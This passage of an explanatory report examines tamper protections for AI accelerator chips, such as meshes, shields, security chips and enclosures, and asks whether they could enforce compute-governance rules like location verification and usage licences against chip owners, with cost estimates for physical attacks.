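One defence is a second mesh on the back of the die. Covic and colleagues propose metal traces there, with through-silicon vias connecting them to a pattern generator and comparator on the front. Each via is 10 micrometres wide, and there is one every 25 micrometres in both directions, so they take up

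(10 / 25)² = 16%

of the area. An Intel server processor of 322 square millimetres would need about 518,000 vias. The overhead would be much smaller if the designer covered only the part of the chip that handles secrets.

The traces are 10 micrometres wide, with gaps of 15 micrometres between them. With silicon 200 micrometres thick, a hole would need an aspect ratio of at least 13 to fit through a gap. An attacker can't fill such a narrow hole with metal but can still make a cut through it, so the mesh might stop them from reading a transistor but not from destroying one. The gaps also leave 60% of the surface uncovered, so a laser could probably still read many of the transistors underneath.

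Covic and colleagues consider an attacker who polishes the traces away and deposits new ones. Polishing shortens the vias and lowers their resistance, so the new traces have to restore it without changing the capacitance too much. This is hard if the chip checks both properties, but the researchers only modelled the shield and the attack. The back shield in *iPROBE* has had little more testing, since its designers probed their test chip only from the front.

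Coatings can block the laser. Rahman and colleagues describe one with a layer of metal between two polymers, which infrared light can't pass through. An attacker can remove it by etching or polishing, so the chip has to check that it is still there. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle* reported in 2021 that no such actively monitored coating was known to be ready for mass production.

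Rahman and colleagues also describe tiny pyramids inside the chip that scatter the reflected light and scramble the image, and a sensor that measures the thickness of the silicon to detect polishing. The thickness sensor would not detect laser imaging of a flip-chip that needs no polishing, and neither defence protects against radio signals sent through the power supply.

Some FPGAs can change the placement and wiring of their circuits while running, so the data is no longer where the attacker expects it. According to *Chypnosis*, researchers have shown that this defends against laser imaging and impedance analysis. Ordinary chips can't do this because their wiring is permanent.

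A designer can also bond two dies back to back, which hides both silicon backs and leaves only the wiring sides exposed. Each of those sides can then have a mesh. But the attacker could still use impedance analysis, and the stack is harder to cool.

Power wiring on the back of a chip blocks infrared light and obstructs an ion beam, but nothing monitors it for tampering. In a typical design, the power wiring faces the package and the signal wiring faces outward under a layer of blank silicon, so a mesh over the signal wiring would again be in the attacker's path.

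## What protects AI accelerators from physical attack today

AI accelerators have some of the protections of a secure chip, including permanent keys and firmware checks. It is harder to tell whether any of them also has a protective mesh or tamper sensors, because a manufacturer can add either without announcing it.

### Keys, secure boot and attestation

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2022, is a well-documented example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes its protections, drawing on a report by the research organisation RAND. Nvidia fuses keys onto the chip at manufacture. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. The chip can then produce an attestation report, a signed statement about its identity and firmware. A trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, isolated from the rest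 of the machine, verifies the report.

Nvidia sells these features as confidential computing, for cloud customers who don't want the server's operator to see their data. The H100 encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor, but not the data in its own memory. Nvidia considers memory inside the package to be out of reach of everyday physical attack tools. That reasoning implies that its threat model (the attacks a designer tries to stop) excludes ion beams and laser microscopes.

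AMD's accelerators contain a secure processor that checks their firmware, and Google puts a separate security chip, Titan, in its servers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that manufacturers build into larger chips. The project publishes the logic, but a mesh is part of a chip's physical layout, so each manufacturer has to decide whether to put one over the Caliptra circuitry.

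An attacker may not need to open the accelerator. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, researchers put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's main processor and its memory and extracted attestation keys. With those keys, they could pass off unprotected work on an Nvidia GPU as protected.

### Whether accelerators have a mesh

The common statement that accelerators lack meshes and tamper sensors combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

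| Protection | Status on the H100 |
|---|---|
| Fused keys, secure boot and attestation | Documented |
| Encrypted traffic to the main processor | Documented |
| Encrypted memory inside the package | Documented as absent |
| Power measurement | Documented, but not as a tamper sensor |
| Glitch detectors and light sensors | Not established |
| Mesh | Not established, probably absent |

The best evidence against relying on a mesh to protect an AI chip is indirect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) reports that researchers have not yet tested existing tamper protections extensively on high-performance AI chips. Most of the research has been on low-power smartcards and microcontrollers. The paper says testing AI chips would probably be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation, and suggests starting with FPGAs. *Open Problems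 in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) also lists anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem.

These researchers might not know about a protection that a manufacturer keeps secret. But Nvidia already sells the H100 partly on security, so it has a commercial reason to advertise a mesh if it has one, just as makers of smartcard shields advertise theirs.

The evidence on voltage sensors is even weaker. An accelerator must monitor its power use to avoid overheating, and the H100 has a counter for this. But a sensor built for power management can be far too slow to detect an attack, as AMD's voltage converter was in the *Chypnosis* experiments.

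### The H100 as a physical object

The H100's die has an area of 814 square millimetres and contains about 80 billion transistors. It is nearly as large as a die can be, because a lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, gets around this limit by joining two large dies in one package.

The die is a flip-chip, and its solder bumps connect it to an interposer, a slab of silicon with its own wiring. Stacks of memory chips sit next to the die on the same interposer, an arrangement called 2.5D packaging. The main version of the H100 has five active stacks.

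The bumps attach to the top metal layer, where a smartcard would have its mesh. In packages of this kind, they are typically about 40 micrometres apart. A full grid at that spacing would have

814 mm² / (0.04 mm)² ≈ 509,000

bumps. Many of them carry power, which the top layers of metal then distribute across the die. A mesh in the top layer would have to leave room for all these connections, and it would protect the side that the interposer already covers.

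The back of the die faces the cooling system, and most of the chip's heat leaves through that side. The most powerful version of the H100 uses up to 700 watts, so anything that covers the back for security has to conduct heat well. Removing the cooling system is an ordinary part of repairing a server, so an exposed back doesn't by itself indicate an attack.

Some owners already take such hardware apart on a large scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. They suggest pairing the components as a defence, so that each one works only with the others it was paired with. They also point out that an attacker could target the connections between the main die, the memory and the interposer without breaching any of the chips.

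### When the owner is the attacker

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from other people, including the server's operator. Under governance proposals, the accelerator would instead enforce rules against its owner. The owner can switch the chip off, send it to a laboratory and practise attacks on other chips of the same type.

O'Gara and colleagues, following Aarne and colleagues, distinguish three kinds of adversary. The first spends little and is very averse to being caught. The second will spend substantial sums but still wants to stay hidden. The third will spend a great deal and doesn't mind if the attack is discovered.

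Signs of tampering can deter the first two kinds if someone inspects the chips. Ansari therefore argues for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware, by analogy with nuclear inspections. This makes sense for a declared data centre that inspectors can visit, but is much less useful for a smuggled chip, because inspectors don't know where to find it.

### Verifying a chip's location

The most developed proposal is for accelerators to prove where they are. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its response with a private key, and the server measures how long the response takes. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most

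*d* = *vt* / 2

away. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a response after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. Ansari reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The true distance is usually much shorter than this limit, since internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. A regulator can get a more precise estimate by assuming typical delays. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker with an unusually fast connection, such as a private fibre line, would then seem closer than they are.

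A smuggler could leave a device at the approved location that forwards each challenge to the real chip, but this would lengthen the delay. Copying the chip's private key to the device would avoid this extra delay, because the device could then respond itself. Location verification therefore depends on the chip's owner being unable to read the key.

The smuggler also needs the accelerator to survive the attack, whereas Tarnovsky could ruin dozens of smartcard chips because he only wanted their contents. Each accelerator has its own key, so the smuggler would have to extract the keys one by one without damaging the chips, unless a software flaw revealed them all.

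### Limiting how much a chip can be used

A second proposal is to make accelerators run only with a valid licence. In the system O'Gara and colleagues describe, the licence is a signed file that allows a particular chip a certain amount of computation. A meter counts how much the chip has used, and a throttle slows or stops the chip once the allowance runs out. In a version from RAND, a GPU with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its performance.

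The chip doesn't need a secret to check a licence. It uses the licence provider's public key, while the private key that signs licences stays with the provider. An attacker wants to change something on the chip instead:

- replace the public key with their own, so that the chip accepts forged licences
- reset the record of licences already used
- stop the meter
- disconnect the throttle

Security modules normally respond to tampering by erasing their keys, which is called zeroization. That would stop this attacker only if the accelerator needed one of those keys to run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making tampering delete a key that the GPU needs to start.

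Petrie proposed protecting the licence check by repeating it thousands of times. In his design, as Ansari describes it, small security blocks across the die each check licences independently and control a piece of logic the chip needs. A block has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would have about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% as many as an H100.

If an attacker had to disable all 10,000 blocks, and each edit had a 99.9% chance of success, they would finish without a failure only about once in 22,000 attempts. But the blocks might share a power supply or clock, so one well-timed glitch could disturb many of them. The blocks are also spread across the whole chip, so no single enclosure or small mesh can protect them.

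The opposite approach is to put all the checks in one separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. A single processor is easier to protect, but an attacker who gets past the enclosure defeats every check at once. The processor would also have to handle all data entering and leaving the accelerator, and Ansari notes that researchers have not yet worked out how much this would slow the accelerator down.

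### Reporting what a chip has computed

Under a third proposal, an accelerator would report on its own work, for example to show that a training run stayed below a legal limit. The H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and the data it sends over its links. But its engineers designed these counters for debugging, and the firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for reports, but also the weakest against a determined attacker.

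If the chip signs its reports, an attacker can steal the signing key and forge reports, or change the count before the chip signs it. A mesh over the key store would help against key theft, but not against changes to the count unless it also covered the counters and the wires that connect them to the signing circuit.

Hiding a large training run would take many false reports. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a developer with more than 100,000 H100s. To hide half of 100,000 chips, an attacker would have to tamper with 50,000, unless one stolen key or software flaw worked on all of them.

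| Proposal | Secret worth stealing | Check worth disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The chip's private key | Any lock that stops a chip outside its approved area |
| Usage licences | None | The licence check, meter or throttle |
| Reports of computation | The signing key | The counters |

The proposals also differ in how soon they could be ready. Ansari considers software-based location checks feasible in the near term, but says on-chip metering and off-switches still require research and development. Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread.

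### The Chip Security Act

As of 5 December 2026, no US law required security mechanisms on exported AI chips, but Congress was close to passing one. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make it harder to smuggle advanced chips to China. According to *Chip Security Act*, PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate version, exporters would have 180 days to equip their chips with location verification and would have to report any diversion or tampering, with stronger protections to follow later.

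The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

The House version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware, physical security and periodic audits at the customer's site. The department would choose among these options, so it could enforce the law without requiring meshes or tamper sensors. Rehman would prefer random inspections, because owners could prepare for periodic audits by moving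 chips around.

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills due to be part of the Senate's annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China objected. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law if it stayed in the final text.

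### The manufacturers' objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives seem to have been more optimistic in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said they reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

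The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the act, also says Nvidia agrees that it can verify locations with software, using security features its chips already have. This makes the industry's claim of infeasibility hard to accept for a basic location check. An owner with a laboratory might still defeat the check, depending on how well the existing chips protect their keys.

Nvidia has publicly objected to outside control of chips. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should have no backdoors or kill switches because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This is a serious objection to licences and remote off-switches, which let someone other than the owner stop a chip, but a weaker one to a location check that only reports where the chip is.

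## What meshes and sensors would add to an AI accelerator

A designer could put a mesh over the accelerator's whole die, shield only the root of trust (the small part of the chip that holds its keys and checks the first software it runs), keep the keys in a separate hardened chip, or enclose the entire board.

| Option | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh over the whole die | Probing and edits from the covered side | The other side of the die | Metal layers, or about 16% of the area for a mesh on the back |
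| Shield over the root of trust | Most probing of the keys | Meters, throttles and wires outside the shield | About 0.004% of the die, plus design work |
| Separate security chip | Theft of the keys inside it | The link to the accelerator, and the accelerator itself | An extra part and an encrypted link |
| Enclosure around the board | Access with tools, if it detects the breach | Attacks through the cables, and openings it fails to detect | Cooling, cabling and repairs |

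### A mesh over the whole die

On the H100, a mesh in the top metal layer would take space from the power and signal connections to the solder bumps. With a supply of about 1 volt, 700 watts requires a current of about 700 amperes. If the mesh displaced enough power wiring to raise its resistance by 10 millionths of an ohm, the voltage at the transistors would fall by another 7 millivolts, and the chip would waste about 5 more watts as heat. A mesh in a lower layer would still take space from the power connections, because they would have to pass through it.

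The mesh would also need 814 metres of wire to cover the H100's 814 square millimetres at a pitch of 1 micrometre, and one manufacturing defect anywhere along it could set off the alarm permanently. The designer would have to divide the mesh into zones and let the factory switch off the faulty ones, but an attacker might then find a way to switch off the others.

The mesh would protect the side of the die that the interposer already covers. An attacker would have to detach the die to reach that side and then supply its power and signals some other way, whereas reaching the back only requires removing the cooling system.

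A mesh on the back of the chip would face the attacker, but it needs connections through the silicon, called vias. In the design by Covic and colleagues, the vias take up 16% of the protected area. On the H100, that would be about 1.3 million vias and 130 square millimetres. The chip is only 44 square millimetres below the lithography limit of 858, so the mesh would displace about a tenth of its circuits. A laser could still read many of the transistors through gaps in the mesh.

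### Shielding only the root of trust

A shield over a small block takes very little silicon. If the root of trust occupies 1 square millimetre of an 800-square-millimetre die, a shield with the 3% overhead that Wang and colleagues calculated for internal shields would add 0.03 square millimetres, or about 0.004% of the die.

Much less efficient protections would also take up little of the die. A conventional active shield with an overhead of 400% would add 4 square millimetres, or 0.5% of the die. Tripling the block's logic, which is roughly what the defence against *Chypnosis* did to a small encryption unit, would add 2 square millimetres, or 0.25%. Engineering would probably cost more than the extra silicon. Researchers designed and tested internal shields for processes of 32 nanometres and older, so a manufacturer would have to redo much of that work for a current accelerator.

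The shield does not protect the back of the block. A probe detector, which detects probes from either side, may be a better addition than a second shield below the secret wires. The block also needs a way to clear its keys without a clock.

Even a perfect shield over the keys doesn't protect the wires that leave the shielded block. If the root of trust controls the accelerator through a single "run" signal, an attacker can force that signal at a point outside the shield without needing the keys.

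The security blocks that check licences all over the die avoid this single signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how each one works:

1. It starts with a usage allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to the licence provider.
3. The provider signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry, then raises the allowance.
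4. Each permitted operation lowers the allowance. At zero, the block stops the piece of logic it controls.

The attacker therefore gains nothing by switching the chip off. Petrie suggests placing the security transistors right next to the logic they control, so that an edit risks breaking both. He also suggests duplicate counters, so that one edit isn't enough to defeat a block.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once the designer adds glitch detectors and protection against power measurements. But 10,000 blocks of twice that size would still make up only 1% of the H100's transistors. Checking that every useful path through the chip passes through several blocks may be a bigger problem, since an attacker could otherwise run only the parts without blocks.

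### A separate security chip

A separate chip can have all the protections of a bank card without changing the accelerator's die. It can also come from a different manufacturer, which matters if the parties to an agreement don't trust each other's chip designers.

The weak point is the link between the security chip and the accelerator. If the chip only sends a fixed "all clear", an attacker can cut the wire and imitate the signal. In a better design, the accelerator sends the chip a new random number each time and runs only if the chip returns a valid signature on it. The attacker then can't imitate the chip without its key, and cutting the link stops the accelerator.

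A separate security chip protects the signing key well, but the accelerator needs its own protection because it still has to check the chip's signatures. An attacker could use an ion beam to edit the checking circuit so that it accepts every answer as valid. The attacker could also connect one genuine security chip to several accelerators, unless the manufacturer pairs each chip with one accelerator.

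Another approach is to put the security chip in the path of the accelerator's data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this an interlock and suggests building it into the network card, which third parties could replace. The interlock encrypts everything that leaves the protected area, so other machines can't use the data without its cooperation. The paper estimates the work of encrypting each of the H100's main links as a share of the chip's computing power:

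| Link | Data per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To other servers and the main processor | 128 GB | 0.5% |
| Between nearby accelerators | 900 GB | 3% |
| To the memory stacks | 3,000 GB | 11% |

An interlock in the network card covers only the slowest of these links. An attacker could still use the accelerators inside one server without going through it, although training a large model takes many servers.

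A poorly protected link can undermine the rest of the system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack on server memory takes three minutes, after which the processors' confidential computing features can no longer be trusted. The attacker also has to compromise the operating system, but this is hardly an obstacle for someone who owns the server and already controls its software.

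A central security chip inside the accelerator's package would have a shorter link, but not necessarily a safer one. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) warns that such a chip can monitor only part of the package's activity, so a malicious component can bypass it. An untrustworthy manufacturer could also compromise the security chip itself.

### An enclosure around the board

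An enclosure puts the mesh in the walls of a box around the die, where it takes no space from the chip's wiring and covers the front, the back and the memory stacks together. A circuit inside the box checks the mesh's conductors, much as in a passive shield.

Manufacturers already sell such enclosures for small security modules. In April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. It reported that no public break of these products was known, though someone had broken an older IBM module. The makers publish little about how the enclosures work, so the lack of public breaks is limited evidence that they are secure.

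An enclosure would also make voltage attacks harder if it contained the converters that produce the accelerator's core supply. The *Chypnosis* attack required removing capacitors from one board, which would have meant getting inside the enclosure first.

**Cooling.** Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave the box. One option is to put the mesh between the chip and its cooler. A layer of thickness *t* and thermal conductivity *k* over an area *A* then raises the chip's temperature by

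Δ*T* = *Pt* / (*kA*),

where *P* is the power. For the H100 at 700 watts, 5 micrometres of ordinary plastic insulation, with a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin, would add 21 °C. At 100 micrometres it would add 430 °C, which no chip would survive. Copper conducts about 2,000 times as well, so the insulation between the wires matters much more than the wires do.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure. Air cooling needs openings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests filling them with metal-coated foam so that no straight path leads inside. Liquid cooling seems easier to secure, because the coolant can circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe has to run from outside to the chip.

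An enclosure can also use radio to detect when it is opened. An antenna inside sends signals, and a receiver measures how the walls and components reflect them. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) note that moving fans can change these reflections even without tampering. They also expect a determined attacker might build a copy of the enclosure to practise on.

**Cabling.** Power and data cables have to cross the wall. An attacker might get a tool in where they cross, and can measure or disturb the signals on them without opening anything. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Makes a Chip Tamper Proof*, the rules for payment terminals already cover cables, and also require a tamper-proof case and a shield on any chip that holds card data. An accelerator's cables carry far more data than a terminal's, so their encryption has to be much faster.

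**Power.** The sensors need electricity even when the accelerator is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery, or a continuous supply during shipping like the one refrigerated goods have today. An enclosure can work without a battery if it derives a key from its own walls, an approach Rambus was researching for chips. But deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks, so O'Gara and colleagues propose using the same sensors for continuous monitoring once the accelerator is running.

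If the key protects firmware that every accelerator shares, one leaked copy could be enough to restart all of them after tampering.

An alarm that destroys the accelerator avoids this problem. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas presented a way to destroy a processor when a sensor detects tampering, and described the method as immediately deployable. The manufacturer could seal the chip and sensor together at the factory, which would also protect the chip in transit.

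**Repairs.** If nobody can open the enclosure, any accelerator with a serious fault is lost. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. That is at most about 360 unexpected hardware faults, or roughly 15 a year for every 100 accelerators. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 would have up to 11 faults a year. It would lose far fewer accelerators than that, because many faults only need a restart or are elsewhere in the server. The owner could include spare accelerators in each rack, though this works better in some networks than in others.

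A larger enclosure is easier to design because it needs less adaptation to the chip, but one breach exposes many accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* guesses that developers would accept an added cost of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. If an H100 costs about $30,000, these percentages come to $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000 per accelerator.

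### Whether normal operation would trigger the alarm

Voltage sensors are harder to use on an accelerator than on a smartcard, because the supply voltage dips whenever thousands of arithmetic units start working at once.

At 2 gigahertz, the clock period is 500 picoseconds. If normal voltage dips slow the gates by up to 10%, a glitch detector's test path has to take less than about 455 picoseconds. Manufacturers tune accelerators for speed, so the slowest real path may take almost as long. Sensors across the whole die would then either raise false alarms or miss real glitches.

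The root of trust doesn't have to run that fast. At 200 megahertz, the period is 5 nanoseconds, and the same dips would limit the test path to about 4.5 nanoseconds. If the slowest real path takes 3 nanoseconds, that leaves a wide margin. The block can also have its own voltage regulator, which keeps out much of the disturbance from the rest of the chip. Sensitive voltage detectors therefore seem practical around the root of trust, but probably not around the arithmetic units.

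O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms can disrupt training even if they are rare on each chip. Meta's 466 interruptions averaged 8.6 a day. One false alarm per accelerator every ten years would have added 4.4 interruptions a day across its 16,000 accelerators. If each alarm had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1,600 chips a year, worth $48 million. A destructive response would need a rate closer to one false alarm per chip every thousand years, which would destroy 16 chips a year in a cluster of this size. Confirming such a rate would require testing a very large number of chips.

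### What an attack on thousands of chips would cost

Ansari argues that even a state couldn't economically edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, but gives no cost estimate. A simple formula helps to test this claim. If an attacker wants to unlock *N* accelerators, each one costs

*F* / *N* + *c* / *y*,

where *F* is the cost of working out the attack, *c* is the cost of the work on each chip, and *y* is the share of chips that survive.

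Tarnovsky's study of a smartcard chip cost about $200,000. An accelerator would take more work, and the practice chips are far more expensive. Tarnovsky reportedly ruined 80 smartcard chips, and ruining that many accelerators would cost $2.4 million. A reasonable guess for *F* might be $10 million, which is $1,000 per chip if the attacker unlocks 10,000.

Seven hours on an ion-beam machine at $350 an hour costs $2,450 per chip. Reading a 128-bit key with a laser, one bit at a time, would cost about $22,000 at the speed *Chypnosis* reported.

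The formula leaves out the cost of the chips the attacker ruins. For every success there are (1 − *y*) / *y* failures, and each failure costs the attacker one accelerator, priced at $30,000 in the table.

| Work per chip | Share that survive | *F* / *N* + *c* / *y* | Including ruined chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,450 | 90% | $3,700 | $7,100 |
| $2,450 | 50% | $5,900 | $35,900 |
| $2,450 | 10% | $25,500 | $295,500 |
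| $22,000 | 90% | $25,400 | $28,800 |
| $22,000 | 50% | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| $22,000 | 10% | $221,000 | $491,000 |

If one edit is enough and 90% of the chips survive, unlocking an accelerator costs about a quarter of its price. To unlock 10,000 accelerators, the attacker would need 70,000 hours of work, or only eight ion-beam machines running around the clock for a year. At a few million dollars each, the machines would cost far less than the accelerators, which are worth $300 million.

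On these figures, Ansari's claim is too strong for a chip with a single weak point. But the figures for *c* come from older, much smaller chips with coarser features, and *y* is a guess. For an attacker who wants only 100 accelerators, the initial study alone would also add $100,000 to the cost of each chip.

The survival rate has the largest effect. Lowering it from 90% to 10% raises the total cost of the cheaper attack about fortyfold, mostly because of the ruined accelerators. A sensor that destroys the chip after a failed attempt could therefore deter attackers more than a denser mesh that only adds a few hours of work. However, attackers can improve the survival rate by practising on a small number of chips first.

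An attack that costs more than an accelerator's normal price may still be worthwhile, because a buyer who can't get one legally may pay well above that price, and a government may care more about the computing power than the money. Petrie designed his security blocks to resist a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which allows up to $100,000 per chip. In the table, only the attacks with a survival rate of 10% cost more than that.

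Thousands of security blocks could make the attack much more expensive, because Petrie says an attacker would have to disable most of them. Making 5,000 edits at one minute each would take 83 hours of machine time, which costs about $29,000. If each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time, less than 1% of the chips survive, and each unlocked accelerator costs nearly $9 million. At 99.99%, about 61% survive and the cost falls to around $69,000. The claim that such attacks are uneconomical is much more convincing for this design, but it depends on how reliably a machine can repeat the same small edit. It also assumes that no software flaw or well-timed glitch defeats many blocks at once.

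Petrie expects the small features of modern accelerators to help protect them, because most gallium beams can't resolve details on chips made below 7 nanometres. The forum user jonathan h, who recruits for TamperSec, a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware, replies that gallium machines can edit at about 7 nanometres and that helium machines are available at three to five times the cost. TamperSec benefits if people believe such attacks are practical. But Thermo Fisher sells circuit-edit systems for chips below 7 nanometres, so edits at this scale are possible, though how often they succeed on a working accelerator is much less certain.

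### Shared keys and unique keys

The cost per chip is much lower if all the chips share a key, because the attacker pays for one successful extraction and can use the key on every chip. With *F* at $10 million and 100,000 accelerators, the cost is about $100 per chip, even if reading the key takes weeks. No affordable mesh could make up for this, because making the extraction ten times as expensive would add only a few dollars per chip.

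If each chip has a unique key, the attacker has to pay *c* / *y* for every chip. Unique keys cost the manufacturer little compared with a mesh, and each H100 already has its own. But a chip with a unique key can still depend on a shared secret elsewhere, such as the common firmware inside an enclosure or the private key that signs licences. Petrie recommends using different licence keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use them.

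A backdoor, like a shared key, can compromise many chips at once. Ansari considers backdoors a more serious threat from governments than physical attacks on individual chips, since one change during design or manufacturing affects the whole production run. A mesh doesn't help against a backdoor, because the chip already contains the attacker's circuit when it leaves the factory.

### How much protection is enough

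Governance researchers began to treat physical tampering as a central problem in 2024. RAND's report that year, as Ansari quotes it, found that the H100's security features don't protect the processor's operation from physical attack and called for more research. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. It recommended making chips tamper-evident first, so that an attack leaves permanent traces, and working towards full tamper-proofing in later generations.

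In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed combining a processor that checks an accelerator's work with an enclosure that protects both, in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They were confident that some version was feasible but thought early versions might have to compromise on security. The 2025 follow-up, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimates that adapting existing tamper-evident methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that an enclosure could be ready in one to three years. New accelerators with built-in protections would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the older chips in leading-edge AI development.

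Ansari considers it enough for companies and criminal groups if cheating costs more than complying. This standard is sound for a company that can buy a licence for a small fee. Even a cheap mesh or voltage detector could make cheating unattractive, particularly if the company also risks a fine. The standard is much harder to apply to anyone who can't get accelerators without cheating, because there is no cost of compliance to compare with.

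There is also little evidence about how much any protection would raise the cost of an attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost for each additional device is difficult to estimate. Red-team tests on working accelerators could measure that cost, which is *c* / *y*, the most important part of the sum. Until someone publishes such tests, a treaty that relies on tamper-proof chips would depend on a guess about it. This uncertainty is a reason to test the protections rather than leave them out, especially since shielding the root of trust is so cheap.

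The alternative is to rely more on enclosures and inspections. If someone has tampered with 5% of a large group of accelerators, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered unit. If the share is 1%, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same chance. These odds hold only if the inspector can recognise a tampered chip. An ion-beam edit can be too small to find without taking the accelerator apart, but a broken seal or enclosure is quick to spot. A tamper-evident enclosure therefore makes inspections much more effective, even if it doesn't stop the attack.

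*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and on-site inspectors. If these can't give enough assurance, the owners have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. The treaty could therefore work even if every mesh and sensor failed, but the owners would lose the use of their chips.

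Monitoring the data centre's cables is another way to depend less on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything entering or leaving. An inspector can later demand the original data behind randomly chosen fingerprints. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 such checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Both sides can observe the device's output through optical splitters, so neither has to trust a processor made by the other.

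This avoids the cost of protecting each accelerator, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. But inspectors still have to watch the building for hidden connections, and the method doesn't detect accelerators in undeclared data centres. Only protections that travel with a smuggled accelerator can help once it's gone, and its new owner can take as long as they like to defeat them.
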